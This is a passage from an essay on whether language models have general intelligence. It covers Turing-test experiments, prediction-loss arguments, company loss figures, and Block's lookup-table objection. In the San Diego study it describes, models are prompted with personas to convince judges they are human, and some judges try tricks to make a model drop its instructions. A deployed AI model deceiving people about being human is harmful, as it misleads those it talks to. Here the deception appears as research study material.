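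The argument from other minds can support a claim about evidence. We have only other people's behaviour to go on, so if a machine behaves the same way, we should draw the same conclusion. The argument can also support a claim about what intelligence is, and for this people usually turn to functionalism. But functionalism alone doesn't quite show that output is enough. Functionalists care about what a state does inside the system as well as the system's output, and two systems could give identical answers while working quite differently inside. To conclude that output is enough, one must add that nothing unintelligent could produce such output, and imagined devices such as the lookup-table machine are meant to refute that claim.

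One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, offers a version of this view that requires slightly more than the right output. An experienced painter and a child slapping paint about might make the same movements, but only the painter's movements show skill. The contributor defines a skill as a disposition to succeed intentionally, which means representing oneself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. A model carrying out a request therefore shows skill only if it represents its steps as means to an end. The contributor sees no barrier in principle to a model doing this, and thinks we can determine whether it does without settling whether it is conscious.

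Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the argument from other minds on grounds of evidence. In his comments on Daily Nous, he says we don't infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour alone, because we also know that they are people who produce it in much the way we do. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit. Similarly, Maudlin thinks that knowing engineers built a language model to produce human-sounding text is a reason to demand more evidence of its intelligence, and he denies that this is prejudice. He would more readily infer intelligence from the behaviour of a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

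If origin is only one more piece of evidence, as the fruit example suggests, then enough good behaviour ought to outweigh it, much as the shopper could cut the fruit open or plant the seeds. But when another commenter asked whether any performance would be good enough, Maudlin said no, citing the lookup-table machine. Without that thought experiment, his objection raises the amount of evidence needed but doesn't show that no amount would be enough.

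### The case in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks applied the argument from other minds to existing systems in their comment of February 2026. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they wrote that we assess other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without peering inside their heads. They wrote that no single test is decisive, "but evidence accumulates", and asked that machines get the same treatment.

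Johnson, who wrote the statement that the authors' university put out, explains what they mean by general intelligence. Breadth is ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains. The authors sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
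- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 they placed the leading language models at the second tier. They don't require the third tier, because few people reach it. For the same reason, they don't require perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind organized like a human one. They reply separately to critics who demand learning or initiative.

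The authors say that there is no "bright line", and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but we can still recognize a bald man. The lack of an exact threshold is a problem only for borderline cases, and they think that language models are no longer borderline, since we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence". Someone who disagrees has to name an ability that ordinary people have and the models lack, or explain why the evidence about the models should count for less.

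Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, points out that the authors use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet treat the demand for a body as bias towards humans. He objects that the definition already uses humans as the standard, so if controlling a body is a cognitive task, a system without one falls short. The authors reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, in the same discussion, answers that Hawking did have a body, and that people who insist on embodiment often mean that an intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings. He adds that an alien on the radio might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

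A contributor to Leiter Reports thinks the authors have set the bar low. Models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and a person with those resources would surely do at least as well. The contributor likens calling the models intelligent to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. But a projectile can't turn round or land on a branch, and anyone watching long enough would notice. If a model has similar limits, further tests should reveal them, so the comparison is a reason for better tests.

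Easwaran objects that the authors assume humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Chen's own summary is that current language models have general intelligence *insofar as* individual people do. A reader who thinks human abilities are a bundle of specialized tricks can accept this and conclude that neither people nor models have general intelligence.

The authors also rely on a different standard from Turing's. They claim that frontier models do as well as people across a broad enough range of tasks, not that anyone would mistake one for a person in a long conversation. A judge who found a witness that could win olympiad medals, draft contracts and discuss Tang poetry in forty languages would know it was the machine, because no single person could do all of that. The authors' claim is easier to establish in one respect, because the models need not copy human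 weaknesses.

### The test at San Diego

Two cognitive scientists at the same university carried out the experiment that corresponds to the lowest tier. They announced results in March 2025, and Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published the full study with a longer replication. (This is Benjamin Bergen; the co-author of the *Nature* comment is Leon Bergen.)

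Jones and Bergen had already run a simpler version, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people as human 67% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge in a two-party test can call everyone human. In the three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must choose which one is human, so random guessing gives 50%.

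The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw a split screen with a conversation on each side, could send messages of up to 300 characters, and had five minutes before choosing. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. The software delayed each machine reply according to its length, so that speed wouldn't give the machines away.

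The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Every language model received a prompt with recent news, some facts that the other participants would know, and instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human, including games from the fifteen-minute replication.

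| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 69% of the time, and Prolific participants did so 76% of the time. Without the persona, the undergraduates usually identified the same model as the AI. They may have been better judges than the Prolific participants because they could ask one another about campus lunch spots. Neither knowing a lot about language models nor using chatbots often consistently helped people spot the AI.

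Jones and Bergen deny that the need for a persona undermines the result, because every program needs instructions and a model without any would simply admit to being an AI. But the result depended heavily on those instructions, and people wrote them. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. That gap matters here because general intelligence ought to include working out how to reach a goal. GPT-4.5 passed with human advice, so the result belongs to both, much as an agent's results belong to the model together with its harness.

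The judges' questions matter as much as the score. Turing expected interrogators to ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In the San Diego games, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about feelings, opinions or humour in half, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their choice, they most often cited the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, since a modern model has to imitate it.

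Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. They argue against the idea that the models passed through superficial tricks alone, because to reach 50% a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is up against. That is a fair reply to the claim that slang was enough. But a judge who asks a witness about its weekend learns little about whether it can do mathematics, so a pass in these conditions is weak evidence of broad ability, even if the model has it.

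### Later and harder versions

Other researchers have made the test harder in several ways, with mixed results. In *Who are you?* the machine has to imitate a particular person to people who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and gave the author's friends and colleagues up to ten minutes to judge it. The judges preferred the system to a friend's imitation of the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but so few rounds could have revealed only a very large difference. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a separate study in which imitations built from a volunteer's messages did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

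Group conversation seems to help the judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in mixed discussions distinguished AI participants from human ones with 72% accuracy. The AI participants' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which may have made many of them easier to identify. AI judges in the same experiment were 47% accurate, which is about chance.

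Passing as human is harder still in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and listeners took the best English one for a human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. Turing would have called this test unfair, because he chose typing so that tone of voice couldn't affect the result. But if a definition of AGI includes speaking like a person, the result counts against the systems in that study.

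Longer conversations haven't clearly helped judges so far. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, longer conversations improved accuracy against LLaMa but not overall, and GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed when every conversation ran for fifteen minutes. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which showed judges AI-written discussions among several users, also found no significant overall effect of length. All these conversations are short, so the results don't show that time doesn't matter.

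### What "cannot tell" means

The claim that a judge "cannot tell the difference" needs a numerical threshold. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition from cryptography. A judge faces the real thing half the time and an imitator the other half, and the imitator passes if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance. Someone has to choose ε, and an experiment has to be large enough to detect it. With 150 trials, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a study of that size can't distinguish a judge who is right 54% of the time from one who is guessing.

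A model can pass under this definition even if its conversations differ from a human's. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so they were right in only 27%, well under the limit. But reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73%. The model's conversations therefore differed from human ones in a way that judges reliably reacted to, though the difference led them to pick the machine as the human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this oddity and reply that some people would also beat others at seeming human.

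To rule out reversals, and any other trick that a cleverer judge might find, we can ask how well the best possible judge would do. Let P(x) be the probability that a person gives response x, and Q(x) the probability that the machine does. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. An ideal judge, who knows both distributions, names whichever source was more likely to give the response. If each source is equally likely beforehand, this judge is right with probability

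½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + ½ TV(P,Q)

and nobody can do better. In the coffee example, people write "milk" 75% of the time and "sugar" 25%, while one model gives each word 50%. TV is 0.25, so the best judge says "human" after "milk" and "machine" after "sugar", and is right 62.5% of the time. Turing had an inkling of this. He remarked that a digital computer could pass for a less exact calculating device, when asked for π, by choosing at random among values like 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities.

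The strongest argument for this view comes from total variation (TV), which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. If a machine's side of a conversation is within 0.01 of a person's in TV, then its chance of passing any exam that fits into that conversation is within one percentage point of the person's. The exam could cover algebra, law, an invented language to be learned on the spot, or questions that nobody has thought of yet. So someone who defines general intelligence by performance, and who accepts typed tasks, cannot consistently grant it to the person and deny it to the machine. Anyone who objects must say that intelligence depends on something other than performance, or on tasks that can't be done through a keyboard.

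Mitropolsky and colleagues explain that nobody can verify that condition directly, because there are infinitely many possible conversations to check. They instead let a judge choose the questions, so the quality of the test depends on the judge. They had nine language models imitate and judge one another, and the scores ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do. Those judges asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human judges have in published Turing tests. These results modestly support the idea that imitation tracks ability when the judge tests ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe how a capable imitator could fail for a trivial reason. If every copy of the target knows a password, an imitator that has never encountered a copy can't supply it.

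Length comes in through predictive loss. An inequality due to the mathematician Mark Pinsker uses the gap KL(P‖Q) to limit the distance between the distributions:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

KL is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the coffee model, KL is 0.131 nats, which gives an upper bound of 62.8% on the judge's accuracy, just above the true maximum of 62.5%.

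The gaps add up over a conversation, token by token. The judge's own messages add nothing, because the judge's habits are the same with either partner. Suppose a model has an average gap of only 0.0001 nats per token, more than a thousand times smaller than the coffee model's. After n tokens from the witness the total is 0.0001n, and the ceiling on accuracy is ½ + ½√(0.0001n/2):

| Tokens from the witness | Total KL (nats) | Ceiling on the judge's accuracy |
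|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 85% |

These are limits on the best possible judge, who may not reach them, and a real judge may do much worse. With ten separate answers from the coffee model, the ideal judge would be right 80% of the time, while the formula's ceiling is 90%. But that is still up from 62.5% with one answer, because small differences that mean little in one answer form a pattern over ten.

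The average gap also depends on the text used to measure it. Engineers measure loss on ordinary text, whereas a judge can steer the conversation towards whatever the model handles worst. In San Diego, the interrogators who typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a model drop its instructions were the most accurate, though Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods worked or better judges happened to use them. A model with a tiny gap on web pages might have a much larger one when such a judge questions it.

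The published tests fall near the top of the table. A typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages of at most 300 characters each, about half of them from the witness, who therefore wrote at most about 1,200 characters, or roughly 300 tokens. In the fifteen-minute games, the maximum was about 800 tokens. For a model with the small gap above, the ceilings on a judge's accuracy at those lengths are 56% and 60%, though a judge who sees a person and a machine side by side can do somewhat better. A model could therefore pass both tests and still differ from people in a way that a good judge would detect given 10,000 tokens. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests run for an hour or several hours.

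## The view that predicting text well requires general intelligence

The closer a model's predictive loss is to the lowest possible loss, the harder it is for any judge to tell the model from a person. Some people go further and argue that predicting text well is so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. On this view, "sufficiently capable" means "good enough at predicting text", which engineers can measure without referring to AGI. The claim that a sufficiently capable language model would count as AGI could then turn out to be wrong, so it is not true by definition.

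Sceptics often reply that a language model is "just a next-token predictor", which fairly describes its output but sets no limit on what it can do. A novelist also types one word at a time, and the choice of each word may depend on the plot of the whole book. A better argument for the sceptics is that a model trained to imitate people has no reason to become cleverer than they are.

### Prediction and imitation

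Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, answered that argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. But a model reads the product first, so after 3233 it has to predict 53 and 61. Factoring the product of two very large primes is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet has long relied on that difficulty.

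There are 1,061 four-digit primes, so a model that recognizes the kind of list it is reading but has no idea which prime comes next can only give each one equal probability. Its loss is log₂ 1061, or about 10 bits, on every line. A model that can factor the product avoids this loss. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement at this task even after the model surpasses the author of the list, who may be unable to factor the products.

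A machine that only had to pass for the author, as in Turing's game, could choose its own primes and write a convincing list. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. In his less artificial examples, the results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the laboratory, and a news story depends on that day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers also spend hours or days on text that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

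The argument also applies to human mistakes. A model trained on human text learns to reproduce them, and predicting which mistake a particular person is about to make is harder than making it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone careless and gets each slip right without being careless herself. In his simplest case, a person makes up the nonsense phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" on the spot. A mind that had heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%, which is a prediction loss of only 2.3 bits.

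Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought he had overreached. He wrote that the task GPTs train on is "harder than being an actual human", and critics replied that being human has no ceiling at human ability either, since cleverer people do it better. One reviewer said Yudkowsky had fallen back on a safer claim, that being human isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. That claim is true, and it is enough to answer the argument from imitation, but another commenter noted that the same holds for practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Deep Blue surpassed the best human chess players without becoming any more general, so the lack of a ceiling at human ability can't be what makes text prediction special.

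### Why text might demand breadth

Text prediction might be special because people write about such a variety of things. As Yudkowsky paraphrases Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". For example, the total on a shop receipt depends on the prices above it, so a model that can add will predict the total better than one that can't. Similarly, a ship's log depends on the weather, and a letter of resignation depends on office politics.

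Janus, a pseudonymous writer, developed the idea at length in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. According to Janus, a model trained on a collection of texts could surpass the most capable person who contributed to it. To predict all of the texts, the model would have to capture the patterns that run through the whole collection, including common sense, planning and the sum of recorded knowledge. You could have a conversation with such a model by typing a message, letting it continue the text, and then typing another.

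One of Janus's readers turned this into an argument with premises. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so text models the world. Language models model text. If X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z, so language models model the world. The last premise is weaker than it looks, because each step can leave things out. A photograph of a map shows only the parts of the territory that the mapmaker drew, and a bad photograph may lose some of those.

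Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thought in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, has called language an "AGI-complete" task. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" in computer science. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting a set of lectures into the available rooms. An NP-complete problem is one in this class that all the others can be translated into, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. If language is AGI-complete, then every task that calls for general intelligence can be translated into a task about text, and a system that handled text perfectly could do them all.

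Many tasks are easy to turn into text prediction. A person can translate a sentence into French by writing "The French for this is" after it and having the model predict what follows, or look for a flaw in a contract by writing out the contract and then "Clause 7 conflicts with clause". But a perfect predictor gives what people would write next, which may not be the right answer. After "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it would give people's guesses in the proportions in which people make them. This method therefore works best for tasks that people can already do and write up. Doing those tasks would be enough for AGI on most definitions that compare a machine with people, but it wouldn't provide answers that nobody knows. Text that records measurements is an exception, because the world determines the next token and the writer only copies it down. The term "AGI-complete" is an analogy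 with "NP-complete". Stephen Cook and others proved that particular problems are NP-complete, but nobody has proved that language is AGI-complete.

### From the limit to a real model

These ideas combine into what people call the limit argument. A model with the lowest possible loss gives each token exactly the probability with which people write it. To do that, the model must capture whatever produced the text, including the writers' reasoning. Training lowers the loss, so with enough training a model will reach the lowest possible loss or come close enough.

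The claim about the floor is mathematically true, because the gap is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. But the gap is an average over the contexts that people actually produce, so a context that never occurs in human text adds nothing to it. A model could therefore have no gap and still write gibberish after an opening that no human would write.

It is debatable whether a model must capture what produced human text in order to match it. In principle, a table listing every context with its possible continuations would match human text without capturing anything, much like the lookup-table machine. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ contexts of just twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real model has to predict sentences it has never encountered, with far fewer weights than there are sentences,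 so it must exploit regularities. That is a good reason to expect it to learn arithmetic from receipts, but it doesn't guarantee that the regularities it finds amount to what a person would call understanding the subject.

The claim that training produces perfect prediction is empirical, and taken literally it is false, because no realistic network will factor the enormous numbers in the list of prime products in the few steps it has for each token. One commenter who disagreed with Yudkowsky saw no reason to think these networks could predict that well with any realistic size and amount of text. Someone could also accept all of Yudkowsky's examples and still expect models to stop improving well short of general intelligence.

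Proofs that start from perfect prediction may also assume their conclusion. Human text includes exam papers with answer keys in every subject, so any system that predicts all of it perfectly can, among other things, pass those exams, however it works. The argument still has some content, because it is surprising that the average prediction loss over recipes, gossip and computer code should depend on so many abilities, when perfect play at Go requires hardly any of them. But to apply to real models, a proof would have to start from a loss that training can reach and show which abilities come with it.

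Predictive loss is averaged over all tokens, so a difference in reasoning ability can barely affect it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a hard piece of reasoning, and that a model that can't do the reasoning has a loss of 10 bits on that token, while a model that can has a loss of zero. If they do equally well on everything else, their average losses differ by only 0.001 bits per token. Gradient descent therefore also pushes a model much less towards reasoning than towards common words and spelling. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens predictive loss to a person's reaction time, which is somewhat related to intelligence but doesn't rise and fall in step with it.

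### What text leaves out

Another objection is that human text doesn't contain enough information about the world. Much of what people know, such as how to ride a bicycle or when a loaf feels ready, has never been written down in any detail. Several worlds might also have produced the same text, and a model trained only on text couldn't tell which one it was in.

Defenders of the limit argument can accept both points. If two worlds would produce the same text, now and in future, the difference between them can't affect how well anyone does on a typed task. People also communicate most of their purely intellectual work in words, so it leaves traces from which a model can learn. If a definition of AGI includes baking, the objection succeeds against a model trained only on text. Developers could add images, sound and video to the training data, but the argument would then no longer be about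 predicting text.

The reply is also stronger for an unlimited supply of text than for the finite amount that exists. Everything people have written about a disease could fit two theories of it, even if text they might have written would tell the two apart. A model that predicts text well could know which experiment to propose, but like a human reader, it would still need to run the experiment or look at a patient to find out which theory is right.

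### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has argued that next-token prediction fails for a different reason. When a model makes a mistake, it continues from text that is now unlike its training data, so further mistakes become more likely. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and that one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so even an excellent predictor could fail at almost every long task.

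Early chatbots did behave like this. In one example from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a model analysing a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has learned little about recovering from it and carries on as if the queen were gone. Published writing in general contains few examples of recovery, because authors usually fix their mistakes before publication.

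The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if mistakes can't be corrected. Someone analysing a chess game who writes that the queen is gone can look at the board again, see that it is still there and cross out the sentence. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but catches 99 out of 100 of them, only 0.01% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one rises to about 90%. Departures from human text also aren't always mistakes, since a judge may be able to tell a model's writing from a person's even when everything in it is true.

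Long tasks therefore test the objection directly. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates how long a programming task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results:

| Model | Length of task for a human programmer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
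| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The last estimate, from February 2026, is very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee adds that these tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. Still, suppose a 12-hour task takes a model 100,000 tokens and it succeeds half the time. Its chance of a fatal error per token can't be much above 0.0007%, whereas at 1% it would essentially never finish.

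A weaker form of LeCun's objection still holds. Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer, and a model that can't check its work will eventually fail. But the same is true of people, who depend on drafts, tests and colleagues for projects that take a year.

### What post-training does to the argument

The models in that table aren't evidence that text prediction alone was enough, because developers had put all of them through post-training. After post-training, "next-token predictor" is a misleading description of what a model has learned to do. The model still produces a probability for every possible next token, but that probability no longer estimates how often people would write the token.

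Post-training can make a model a better assistant but a worse predictor of human text. In the coffee example, a perfect predictor gives "milk" a probability of 75%. Suppose post-training rewards the model for answering "milk", the most likely answer, until it gives "milk" 99%. The model is then right about as often as anyone can be, but its loss on human text has roughly doubled.

Training a model on success at whole tasks also rewards it for noticing its own mistakes. During pre-training, failing to notice them barely raises its loss, since few of its training texts show mistakes. When the model is rewarded only if its program passes the tests, noticing a mistake on line 40 can determine whether it gets the reward. This probably explains much of the self-correction that LeCun's arithmetic does not account for.

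The question of what a pure text predictor could do still matters for interpreting the success of today's systems, though one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had become academic by 2024 because developers were using so many other kinds of training. The limit argument concerns the base model, meaning the network as pre-training leaves it. If most of a finished model's ability comes from pre-training, and post-training mainly brings it out, then the success of today's systems is good evidence for the argument. If post-training creates the ability, their success is evidence for a different and less surprising claim, that a neural network can learn to do many things when engineers reward it for doing them.

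### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders could say little about this view, because AI companies treated the losses of their best models as trade secrets. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes pre-training as building a compressor. Compression and prediction are the same skill, because giving short codes to the tokens that a model predicts are likely, and long codes to the rest, shortens a file to an average code length close to the model's loss. He says that techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning (post-training by reward) mostly "elicit the latent capabilities" of the compressor.

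His figures are log-perplexities, another name for predictive loss, on text that OpenAI kept out of training:

| Loss | Model or abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |

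Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He presents this as a sign of how much a single number captures. It also means that people matched abilities to losses afterwards, which is much easier than predicting them. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a correlation is expected when everything about the models improves from year to year, and doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics.

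The numbers come from a narrower range of text than the limit argument needs. OpenAI took the text from its own codebase, and Pachocki admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2. He also concedes that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. As models approach that limit, he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence, as they would if the last thousandths of a bit depended on hard reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can get a low score on text full of errors by predicting the errors.

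Losses are also hard to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats "accommodate" as a single token with a loss of 4 bits, and another splits it into two tokens with a loss of 2 bits each, the second model has half the loss per token but has predicted the word no better. Microsoft avoided this problem with its MAI-2 Base model, which divides text as OpenAI's models do. It scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that use different tokens could compare results by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, provided they used the same test.

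### A sudden acceleration

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

If loss were a good measure of general intelligence, this would mean that intelligence had also begun to grow several times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from AI doing the research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power at once. That would make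 part of the acceleration a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

Other measures of ability didn't speed up in the same way. To explain this, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, so two models with the same loss may gain very different amounts from writing out more of their reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR published this hypothesis in a format that gets less review than its usual reports.

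### Kaplan's reply

The day before, Anthropic had published its own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to development based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when its pre-training ends, but he thinks it would make a poor limit. His main reason, which also matters for the argument about AGI, is that loss measures the base model and so doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds.

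He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* report the figures:

| Model | Predictive loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

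The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on how low a model's loss may go would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

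These cases aren't unusual. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data, text-prediction loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It is therefore hard to attribute the abilities of 2025's models to better text prediction, which barely improved.

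Kaplan's figures are weaker evidence against the view that good prediction requires intelligence. That view implies that a model with a very low loss must be capable, while o3 is a counterexample only to the converse, that a capable model must have a very low loss. Kaplan writes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and the view requires only a lower bound. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are the fairer comparison because neither is a reasoning model, and the better predictor of the two has the higher score. But two models are a small sample, and how high the lower bound rises as the loss falls remains unknown.

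The figures also don't show whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities that were already in the base model, since the table's entries for GPT-4o and o3 would be the same either way. A better test would give several base models with different losses the same post-training, then compare them on tasks unlike any in that training. If the better predictors' lead grew much larger after post-training, prediction would account for a good share of the resulting abilities.

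Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result at that level would seem to confirm his expectation. If OpenAI named the abilities in advance, as Marcus and Brundage named their ten tasks, a model that reached 0.68 without them would show that the expectation was wrong.

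## The view that the right output does not show intelligence

Some philosophers think that no test of a model's output, whether a judge's questions or a measurement of predictive loss, could establish general intelligence, because an unintelligent device could produce the same output. They hold that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers. If they are right, a model could match people at every typed task and still not be AGI, so it would not be true by definition that a sufficiently capable language model is AGI.

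In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. Philosophers who reject Turing's test think of intelligence as something like a cold. A boy who wants to stay home from school can fake a cold by coughing and groaning, but having one requires a germ. Philosophers who accept the test think of intelligence as something like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. The philosophers who reject the test disagree about what corresponds to the germ. John Searle thinks it is intentionality, meaning that thoughts are about something, while Ned Block thinks it is a certain "richness" in how a system processes information.

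### Block's lookup-table machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument for this view. By "intelligent" he means capable of thought or reason, not cleverer than other people. He starts by improving the behavioural definition of intelligence as far as he can, until it becomes the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. "Capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or playing dumb. "Whatever they may be" means that a machine can't qualify just because the judge happened to ask easy questions. Then he describes a machine that meets the definition:

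1. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team with a very large grant picks them out and records them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
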